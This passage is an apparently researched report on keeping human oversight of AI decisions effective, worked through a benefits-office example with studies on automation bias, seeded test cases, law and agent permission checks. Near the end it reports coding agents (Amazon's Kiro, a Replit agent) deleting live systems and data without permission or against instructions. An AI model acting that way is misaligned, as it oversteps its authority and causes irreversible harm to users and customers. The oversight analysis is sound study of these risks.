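| Deciding whether the system runs at all | The director, or a public body, approves or suspends it | Nothing for her in particular | Individual circumstances |

When a reviewer must approve each decision, no claim is settled until she acts. If she is off sick, claims pile up, so the office needs to decide in advance whether to pay claimants while they wait. If it doesn't pay them, a long delay does much the same harm as a wrong refusal.

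An operator who watches has the opposite problem, because the model stops payments unless he intervenes. If he is off sick, Ana loses her money and nobody notices. Designers may have to accept this risk where a system acts too fast for anyone to approve each step. Gaube and colleagues think that even real-time oversight may be infeasible when several AI agents interact, and that designers might need to build in limits beforehand.

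About 175 of the analyst's 250 flags would be false. That is enough to show that the model's flags are usually wrong, which a reviewer who sees one file at a time might never realise. But the check directly helps at most those 175 people, and the other 3,325 who were wrongly flagged have to wait until somebody changes the model or the manual.

These positions work best together, as long as the people in them share information. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight that leads to retraining or redesign, and compliance oversight that enforces legal and contractual duties. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects the AI system's reading of one patient's scan, a clinical safety officer looks for trends, and a clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions and reports to the vendor. In the benefits office, Ana's reviewer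 would pay her claim and report the problem with four-weekly wages. An analyst would search for everyone else with the same pay pattern, and the director would stop the flags for that group until the vendor fixed the model.

Gaube and colleagues provide a template for writing all this down, which they tried on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Filling it in for the hiring case revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave the work to the other, much the same problem as the one between the office's managers and its reviewers. This is good evidence that filling in the template helps people find gaps in a plan, but they did not measure whether it reduces harm.

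Designers should also decide how much they expect of the overseer. The easiest task is taking over when the AI system fails. Catching individual errors is harder. It is hardest for the person and the system to do better together than either would alone, because the person must also leave correct outputs unchanged. The benefits office needs its reviewers to catch errors. If its managers promise that the reviewers and the model will do better together than either would alone, they need evidence for that too.

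### What an overseer needs, and how to test for it

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier account by Sarah Sterz and colleagues of what makes an overseer effective. The person must be able to intervene, know enough to recognise a risk, be in control of their own conduct (so not exhausted or drunk), and want to do the job properly. An office can turn these four conditions into practical requirements and test most of them before any claimant is at risk.

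Ana's reviewer had no independent information, only the wage record that had caused the model's error. The office can test for this problem by taking a batch of old false flags and checking whether each reviewer's file contained a document that would have revealed the error. If 30% of the files had no such document, reviewers could catch at most 70% of false flags, however well trained or diligent they were. At least 1,050 people a year would then wrongly lose their payments until the office added new information to the files.

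It is hard to give overseers a working understanding of a model. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites evidence that police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. The police showed automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Having the model display its reasons may not help, because Green also cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong. A better test of reviewers' understanding than a written quiz, which would show only that they remember the training course, is to give them two batches of flags, one on housing costs, where the model does well, and one on irregular wages, where it does badly. If they clear flags at the same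 rate in both, they are not using what they know about the model.

Time is the easiest thing for offices to measure, but they still misjudge it. Faas and colleagues gave subject experts 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check them all, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about strategies such as looking for the system's weaknesses or concentrating on borderline marks.

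In the benefits office, one reviewer with 1,500 working hours a year has 18 minutes for each of the 5,000 flags. If obtaining and reading the payslips takes 45 minutes, she can check 2,000 flags properly and only glance at the other 3,000. If she clears 80% of the false flags she checks properly and 10% of those she glances at, 2,170 people wrongly lose their payments. She is as skilled as anyone in the careful office, but that office would have the equivalent of two and a half full-time reviewers doing her job. An office can check whether it has enough reviewers by timing the whole procedure, multiplying by the number of flags in its busiest week, and comparing the result with the hours on the rota.

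To test whether a reviewer can change an outcome, the office should have someone clear a flag in a trial version of the system and follow the claim until it is paid. The office may discover that a clearance waits nine days for a supervisor, or that an overnight update restores the flag. It should also rehearse stopping the whole system, preferably outside working hours, when the person with the password is away.

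The remaining requirement is that reviewers can disagree with the model without facing extra work or a penalty. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff use a risk score when deciding which reports of neglect to investigate. The county requires a written reason and a supervisor's approval for some overrides. Green lists this among the practices that researchers should evaluate. It may discourage careless or prejudiced overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the score quicker than overriding it. The benefits office could ask for an equally long written reason whichever way the reviewer decides. Managers should also check whether reviewers who clear many flags get worse appraisals, and whether the office has a target for files closed per day. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets of this kind, which reward staff for accepting outputs quickly.

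An office may pass each of these tests and still have reviewers who miss errors, so it needs a trial of the whole arrangement. It could have reviewers work through 200 old flagged files with known answers, 140 of them false flags and 60 correct, under normal deadlines. Suppose they clear 112 of the 140 false flags, or 80%. A sample that size leaves a margin of about seven percentage points either way, so the number of people wrongly refused each year could be anywhere from roughly 450 to 950. If 950 would be unacceptable, the office needs a bigger trial or a better process. It should also treat the result as optimistic, because people who know they are in a trial tend to take more care. Fatigue and fading skills will lower the rate later, so the office will have to keep planting such files among real ones.

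A second group of reviewers could decide the same files without seeing the flag, to show how much it sways people. A third group could record a preliminary decision before seeing the flag, which Green says has improved joint decisions in some experiments. Green recommends starting with laypeople in a laboratory, because that is quick and cheap, and then repeating the test with the staff who will do the job. Testing with laypeople can reveal that a screen is confusing, but they lack the staff's experience of the work, such as dealing with payroll departments.

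### Tracking and tracing

These tests treat human control mainly as a way to catch errors. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, offers a broader account that grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons. Its "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Its "tracing" condition requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

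Ana's case fails the tracking condition. The benefit exists to pay people who qualify, and she qualified, but the model responded to the number of paydays in a calendar month. Human control in this sense does not require a person to approve each result. A simple program that converted four-weekly wages into a monthly average would satisfy the condition better than the model did, even without that approval.

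The office can test tracking with pairs of invented claims. If two claims differ only in something irrelevant, such as whether the second payday falls on the 30th or the 1st, the result should be the same for both. If they differ in something relevant, such as a real rise in pay, the result should change. To test tracing, the office can ask who is responsible and then ask that person to explain what the model does badly. The office fails this test if the director signed the contract without understanding the model, while the reviewer understands it but has no say over its use.

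Tracking leaves open whose reasons should take priority when they conflict. The finance ministry may want to save money, the legislature may want everyone who qualifies to get paid, and a model can respond well to one aim and ignore the other. Tracing can also go wrong if the office simply picks a junior reviewer to take the blame. The two conditions are most useful for finding designs in which no one has control, but they can't be used to decide what the office should be trying to do.

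### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green doubts that better design will make most human oversight effective. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other papers on how people should oversee government algorithms. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision.

Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. An agency can get round these restrictions by having somebody approve the output without reading it. Another 14 emphasise that staff keep the discretion to overrule the algorithm, but Green argues that people tend to overrule it in the wrong cases. Judges in several American jurisdictions often rejected a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant, so they jailed more people before trial. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white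 defendants with the same score.

The remaining seven documents require "meaningful" oversight, but Green finds that none of them defines it. They suggest that overseers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. Overseers can usually disagree already. Explanations meant to help them understand the algorithm may backfire, and automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check the machine's work.

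Green thinks the overseer's job is inherently difficult. An agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to catch its bad predictions. Judging someone else's prediction can be harder than making one. If that is right, improving the model makes the overseer's job harder, because the remaining errors are the ones people find hardest to see.

Green's other complaint is that requiring oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a score from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. The Austrian employment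 service defended its algorithm in a similar way, praising it as objective and precise while assuring critics that it was only a "second opinion". Green adds that when such a system does harm, its vendor and the agency's leaders can blame the employee who was supposed to be checking it.

Green instead proposes institutional oversight, a two-stage process in which an organisation or public body reviews whether and how an AI system should be used.

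1. The agency writes a justification. It has to show that no fundamental right rules the algorithm out, that the decision suits an algorithm, that the algorithm is trustworthy enough for what is at stake, and that experiments support whatever human oversight it plans.
2. The public, or a body that answers to the public, reviews the justification. The agency may not use the algorithm until they approve it.

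For the second stage, Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts. Under a 2018 ordinance, city departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, and the city council discusses it in an open meeting before deciding.

How much an algorithm should do depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm can make most or all of the decisions that follow fixed rules. When a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In cases between these two, Green would leave decisions to people and use the algorithm only as far as rigorous research shows that it helps.

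The benefits office probably belongs in that middle group, since the rules on entitlement are fairly definite but 70% of the model's flags are wrong. The model still helps with the search, because a flagged claim is much more likely than a random one to be improper. The careful office would stop 1,350 improper claims a year and wrongly refuse 700 people. Green says that whether this is an improvement depends on the goals of the decision, and no experiment can determine how many wrongful refusals are worth accepting to stop one improper payment. That is a good reason for his second stage, which would at least require the rubber-stamping office to publish its figure of 3,150 wrongful refusals and ask for approval. It is hard to imagine a council voting for that.

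### What institutional review cannot replace

Green's evidence is strongest where people predict something uncertain, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, and have little information that the algorithm lacks. A reviewer who telephones an employer can instead find out a fact. Even for prediction, Green acknowledges that the evidence is mixed. One evaluation in Allegheny County found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. "People often cannot do this" is still a fair summary and a good reason to put the burden of proof on the agency, but a reviewer with payslips and 45 minutes may do better than one without them.

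Gaube and colleagues disagree with Green partly over the definition of "human oversight". They agree with Green, whom they cite, that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control. But they include the people who retrain a system or enforce the rules on it, whereas Green includes only the person judging a single output. Someone who accepted all of Green's evidence could therefore still use Gaube and colleagues' template.

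Dropping the person who hears individual cases and keeping only the institutional review would be the bigger loss. A council can approve a system that makes few mistakes, but one of them may be in Ana's case, and nobody at the meeting will have thought of people with two paydays in a month. Someone who listens to her can learn a fact that no designer thought to collect, make an exception that the rules allow, and give her an answer she can dispute. Green himself sets out much of the case for keeping such a person. He cites the argument that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context, and research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. He does not propose simply removing human oversight.

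A right to a hearing afterwards is not enough, because it relies on people who have already lost something to challenge the decision, and many of them do not know about the right or do not have the time. In the rubber-stamping office, 3,150 people would each have to notice the error and complain. A hearing therefore works better as a backstop for 700 cases than as the main safeguard for thousands, and the person conducting it needs the same information, time and authority as any other overseer.

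Institutional review can also become a formality. The agency that wants the algorithm writes the justification, may well rely on the vendor for the technical parts, and presents it to councillors who have many other items on the agenda. Green's burden of proof applies only to changes, so nobody has to justify existing human decisions, which may be slower, more prejudiced or less accurate than the proposed system. If an agency has measured the error rate of its current process, it could address this by publishing that rate beside the trial results.

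### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight, though it does not apply yet. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as of 27 July 2026. The requirement covers "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Providers can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

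As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable overseers to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system
- stop it safely

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the second check disproportionate.

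The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

These articles cover understanding and authority quite well. They do not mention time, except perhaps as part of "support", and they do not require overseers to have information that the model lacks or to catch a minimum share of errors. The rubber-stamping office could probably produce a training certificate and a stop button, though a regulator could reply that nobody "effectively" oversees a system when 90% of its false flags get through. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the focus on providers does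 not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a vendor can warn reviewers about automation bias in the manual but does not set their deadlines.

Article 14 was due to apply to systems such as the benefits office's from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed it a few weeks beforehand in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explaining that technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these dates:

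| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Those listed by use in Annex III, such as benefits and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Those built into regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* confirms that the new dates cover the deployer's duties in Article 26 as well as Article 14. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an Annex III system on the market before December 2027 comes under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits office that bought its model in 2026 and made no substantial changes to it could have until 2030 to comply. Waiting would be foolish, since none of the tests above depends on the Act.

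### When human involvement counts as meaningful

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Under European guidance from 2018, which Green quotes, human involvement counts only if it is more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

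In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to sign a contract. By the same reasoning, if reviewers at a benefits office uphold nearly every flag, the flag itself could count as the decision, even though a person signs the letter.

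Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that since 5 February 2026 UK law has allowed solely automated decisions with safeguards, where it previously banned them with narrow exceptions. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In judging this, organisations must consider, among other things, how far they relied on profiling, which would include the benefits office's risk score.

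The Act leaves much of the detail to guidance. On 31 March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance for consultation, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Under the draft, reviewers should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. Designing the system does not count as involvement, because the designers finish their work before anyone makes a real decision. For employers, Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* adds that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. Ana's appeal, eight weeks after the refusal, would not qualify. The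 regulator's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently.

The classification matters to claimants because solely automated decisions carry protections. In the UK, the organisation has to tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. An office that wrongly describes its rubber-stamping as meaningful review denies claimants those protections. Managers who are unsure how a regulator would classify their reviewers' work can offer all four protections to everyone they refuse.

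## Keeping human oversight effective over time

In the trial before launch, reviewers at the careful benefits office cleared 80% of false flags. A year later, they have read thousands of files, two of the best have left, and the finance ministry wants faster decisions. They may well be clearing a smaller share of false flags now, and the number of appeals is a poor way to tell.

Oversight can even weaken when the model improves, because reviewers are most likely to lose the habit of checking when few flags are wrong. The office employs them partly in case the model gets worse. Suppose the vendor's new version flags 1,600 claims a year instead of 5,000. It still catches 1,500 improper claims but makes only 100 false flags, so one flag in sixteen is wrong instead of seven in ten. If the reviewers stop checking carefully and clear only 10% of false flags, 90 people wrongly lose their payments,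 far fewer than the 700 under the old model. But if employers then change how they report wages and false flags rise back to 3,500, reviewers who still clear only 10% would let 3,150 through.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias affects reviewers from the first day, and training does not remove it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73%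 for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others.

The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping people rather than bad advice misleading them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) separates the two effects by recording medical experts' judgements before they saw the AI's advice. The experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and giving up a correct answer in 38. Those 38 cases are about 7% of all assessments, but the AI was right in many of the 560, so the share of wrong advice that misled someone must be higher.

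Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI system when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. An office that has its reviewers record a preliminary decision before they see the AI's suggestion should eventually expect pressure to drop that step, because it takes time and nobody can see what it prevents.

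### Rare errors and the habit of approving

People who watch for rare events tend to miss them. The operator in Uber's self-driving test car in 2018 had to watch for rare problems, and so do many people who use AI coding agents, which write and run programs on a user's computer. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission before most commands unless the user changed the settings, and nearly all of those commands were harmless.

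Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it came after 50 or more earlier requests.

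This is the clearest recent measurement of how badly people catch rare errors in AI agents' work, but it probably exaggerates the problem. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been hastier than the others, in which case fatigue does not explain the whole drop. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the requests with an automatic check, which it sells as part of the product.

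Real Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% reported earlier in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Yet they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting a task. So they can be quite critical when a question comes up less often and the answer affects the whole job. The benefits office could therefore ask reviewers for one real decision per file, instead of making them tick "confirmed" on each of twelve screens.

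People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

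That is plausible, since users who approve every step have little left to interrupt. But the most common reason for an interruption, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and a count of interruptions does not measure how many dangerous actions users missed. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had also removed some checks by writing rules that let certain commands run without approval each time.

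### Time and effort

Reviewers hurried by a growing queue may not follow a model's bad advice more often. In the experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts abandoned correct answers at about the same rate, 7%, with and without time pressure. However, when they did follow wrong advice, their estimates seemed to be further from the truth under pressure. There were too few such cases for a proper statistical test, so this is only a hint. If it holds, an office that tracks only how often its reviewers follow bad advice could miss that their errors are getting larger.

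The effort of correcting an error may matter as much as the time available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct wrong labels if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Offices tend to add such work gradually. For example, an office might add a box for the reason code, then a second signature for large payments, and after two years clearing a flag takes eleven clicks while upholding it takes two. Managers can count the clicks for each decision whenever the screen changes.

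### Loss of skill

Reviewers who rely on a model for long enough may lose the ability to do the job without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who examine the bowel with a camera. At the end of 2021, the doctors' four centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, which was on for some days and off for others.

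The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without the system, so other changes that winter could explain the result. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could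 lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which would have helped to settle this.

The patients differed too, but Budzyń and colleagues point out that the later period included more men, which should have raised the detection rate. Adjusting for sex and age did not remove the effect. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the original 28.4%, though that difference could be chance. If the only problem were lost skill on days without AI, the assisted examinations should have gone well. A busy winter or a change in patients could explain the low figure at least as well as lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues conclude instead that earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors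 whose performance it had already worsened.

Two prospective studies found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI, but after adjustment the researchers found no lasting gain or loss. In Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) analysed 4,712 patients at one centre over three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. Detection in the other rooms did not decline.

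The results conflict less than they seem. Pedersen and colleagues' margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of roughly five percentage points, close to the six in Poland. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using the system, whereas the Polish doctors still used it on other days and may have got used to waiting for its marks. A quick loss of skill among experienced doctors is therefore possible but unproven. People who learn a job with AI from the start are a more serious worry, and none of these studies included complete beginners. After five years of ordinary staff turnover, the benefits office may have nobody who has ever decided a claim without a flag on it.

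### Pressure to agree

Reviewers could see agreeing with the model as less risky than overruling it. A reviewer who wrongly overrules the model has to explain herself, but if she agrees with it and both are wrong, she can point to the flag. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI, made this argument about doctors in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain. It is a reasonable guess about how people behave, but the Polish study he was commenting on did not test it.

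People can come to rely less on an AI tool over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and later drifted back. Habit and colleagues' views can move reviewers towards or away from a tool's recommendations, so the benefits office would do better to measure these effects than to assume them. It could give reviewers test files with known answers, half of them with a note that a supervisor has already agreed with the flag. If reviewers clear fewer false flags when they see the note, they are deferring to the supervisor.

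### What a low override rate means

Most offices can already count how often reviewers overrule the model. Suppose this rate falls from 59% to between 10% and 15%. The table uses the old and new versions of the model, with the same assumption as before that reviewers mistakenly clear 10% of improper claims.

| Situation | Share of flags overruled | Share of false flags cleared | People wrongly refused |
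|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, careful reviewers | 59% | 80% | 700 |
| New model, careful reviewers | 14% | 80% | 20 |
| Old model, reviewers have stopped looking | 10% | 10% | 3,150 |
| New model, reviewers have stopped looking | 10% | 10% | 90 |

On a monthly chart, a fall to 14%, which is excellent news, would look almost the same as a fall to 10%, which could be a disaster. The 97% approval rate for Claude Code is similarly ambiguous, because most of the commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Only the planted commands showed that people were missing the dangerous ones.

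Override rates also depend on who is on shift. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, watched experienced British rail signallers use a system that sets train routes automatically. The signallers could intervene at any time, and some intervened much more than others even when conditions at their workstations were very similar. A change in the office's override rate could therefore mean only that one cautious reviewer has gone on leave. The rate is still worth tracking, by reviewer and by type of claim, because a sudden change in either direction is a good reason to check some files.

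### Seeded cases

The surest way to check whether reviewers are still paying attention is to mix seeded cases, which are test cases with known answers, in with the real ones. Airports have done this for more than twenty years. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and a message then tells the screener that it was a test if she raised the alarm, or what she missed if she let the bag through. Real bombs are so rare that an airport could otherwise go for decades without learning whether its screeners would notice one. Seeing threats more often should also help to keep screeners alert. But the test images come from a library of known threats, so a good score is weak evidence that a screener would recognise a new kind of bomb.

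The benefits office can build its seeded cases from old files, including refusals that claimants overturned on appeal. Ana's file should be one of them, with her name and other details changed. Some of the seeded flags have to be correct, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by clearing every flag. The software must also prevent the result of a seeded case from triggering a payment or a letter. Managers should tell reviewers that the office uses seeded cases, but not which files they are, and should use the scores for coaching. If a month of low scores can keep someone from being promoted, reviewers will put their effort into spotting the seeded cases.

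Managers tend to read too much into small tests. Suppose a reviewer catches 40 of 50 seeded errors. Her score is 80%, but she might have been lucky or unlucky with those files, and the 95% interval for her true catch rate runs from about 67% to 89%. If she catches 36 of 50 the following year, her score falls eight points, but the true change could be anything from a 25-point fall to a nine-point gain, so her manager has learned very little about whether she is getting worse.

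To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, the office would need about 300 seeded errors before the change and another 300 after it. That is too many for one reviewer, so the office has to pool results across the team, which can reveal a general decline but not which reviewers are catching fewer errors. Fifty seeded errors are still enough to identify a reviewer who has stopped looking, because someone with a true catch rate of 10% would catch only about five.

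An office can also keep a running total instead of waiting for the end of the year. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* tracked its doctors with a method of this type, called a cumulative sum. If the benefits office expects a catch rate of 80%, it adds 0.8 to the total for every seeded error the team misses and subtracts 0.2 for every one it catches. The total stays around zero as long as the team catches 80%. If the true rate falls to 70%, the total climbs by about 10 for every 100 seeded errors, whereas luck alone would move it by more than 8 only about one time in twenty. Checking the total every day makes false alarms more likely, so the office should wait for a somewhat larger rise before acting.

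### A maintenance routine

For an office with the old model and 5,000 flags a year, the routine might look like this:

| Task | How the office does it | What calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Track override rates and time per file | Every week, by reviewer and type of claim | A sudden change either way; a run of files closed in under five minutes |
| Plant seeded cases | 50 false flags and 20 correct flags a month, across the team | A steady rise in the running total |
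| Cap caseloads | At most nine flags a day per reviewer, at 45 minutes each | A queue of more than a week |
| Rotate staff | Two hours of flags at a time, then other work; a few months a year on appeals | More misses late in a shift |
| Practise without the AI | Half a day a week with the model's output hidden | A lower catch rate than with the flag visible |
| Review claims that the AI did not flag | 500 a year, chosen at random | More than six improper claims |

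The last two tasks can share the same files. Reviewers get a mix of mostly unflagged claims and a few flagged ones, and decide each one without knowing whether the model flagged it. This keeps up their skills and checks the unflagged claims, which nobody normally reviews. At the model's usual error rate, a sample of 500 unflagged claims should contain two or three improper ones, so seven would suggest that the model has begun to miss more. The office should pay the unflagged claims on time and check them afterwards, since it has no specific reason to suspect them.

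Rotation is partly a way to give reviewers worthwhile work. Faas and colleagues warn that long periods of monitoring can be monotonous and far removed from the expertise people were hired for. Their workshop participants wanted to contribute something meaningful and to discuss cases with other overseers. A few months on appeals would suit reviewers well, because they would meet people whom their colleagues had wrongly refused. Rotating too quickly would be a problem, though, because reviewers need time to learn where the model is weak.

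The seeded files would take about 630 hours a year and the unflagged sample another 375. The office needs two and a half reviewers to decide its flags properly, and just over three to do the seeding and sampling as well. If managers don't budget for those extra hours, they will probably drop the seeding in the first busy month, when they most need it. With the new model, seeding on this scale would make up a third of the files reviewers see. An office with so few real flags might reasonably seed fewer files and accept that it can detect only a large decline.

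### When there are too many cases, or too little time

Managers sometimes say there are too many cases to review individually. Often they mean that doing so would cost more than they want to pay. An office that handles 100,000 claims could afford two and a half reviewers' salaries, but if it had 500,000 flags a year, it would need 250 reviewers, and the managers' argument would be serious.

Spending more on oversight helps less when an AI agent acts too quickly for people to intervene. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes a case from December 2025, when Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a defect in a tool that helps cloud customers track their costs. Kiro deleted and rebuilt the live system without asking anyone, and finished before anyone could step in. The service was down for 13 hours for customers in mainland China. Amazon required two people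 to approve such changes by human engineers, but had never extended the rule to agents. The company attributed the outage to user error because an engineer had broader permissions than they should have had. Whoever was to blame, narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, while closer monitoring would not have.

People can gain control by setting limits instead of approving actions, provided that software enforces the limits. Medsker and Virmani describe a case at the coding platform Replit in which an agent wiped a database during a freeze on changes. The user had told it not to touch the data, but it was still technically able to.

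Anthropic has replaced most of Claude Code's permission requests with an automatic check that blocks risky actions. In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, this check stopped 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the check would have allowed. When people pay this little attention, keeping them in the process adds almost no protection, but it does mean they can be blamed when something goes wrong. However, an earlier version of the check let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

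Sampling preserves less control than limits do because, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes, supervision from above detects harm to individuals late. Late detection is good enough when a coding agent makes a bad edit to a file with a saved copy, but correcting an error late doesn't undo the harm to a claimant who has already missed two months' rent. Whether sampling is acceptable therefore depends on whether somebody can undo the error before it hurts anyone, which may differ between decisions in the same office.

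The benefits office could automate only the decisions that favour the claimant. Software would compare the claim with payslips and clear the flag if they matched. People would check a sample of those clearances, and only a reviewer could decide against a claimant. Suppose the software clears 2,000 of the 3,500 false flags and also wrongly clears 100 improper claims. The reviewers then have 2,900 flags left instead of 5,000, and if they still clear 80% of the false ones, 300 people wrongly lose their payments instead of 700. The remaining files would probably be harder, so a rate of 70% may be more realistic, in which case 450 people would wrongly lose their payments. The improper claims that the software clears would cost the office some money, but the office can afford the loss better than a claimant can.

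Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, propose that institutions widen what an AI agent may do only where evidence shows that they can detect its failures, recover safely and keep human control. The office could follow this rule by starting with automatic clearances for housing costs, where the model does well, and adding irregular wages only after the samples show no errors. Whoever makes that decision should still review some claims every week, because people who no longer know how to do the work will find it hard to set sensible limits for it.

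## Noticing harm, stopping it and reporting it

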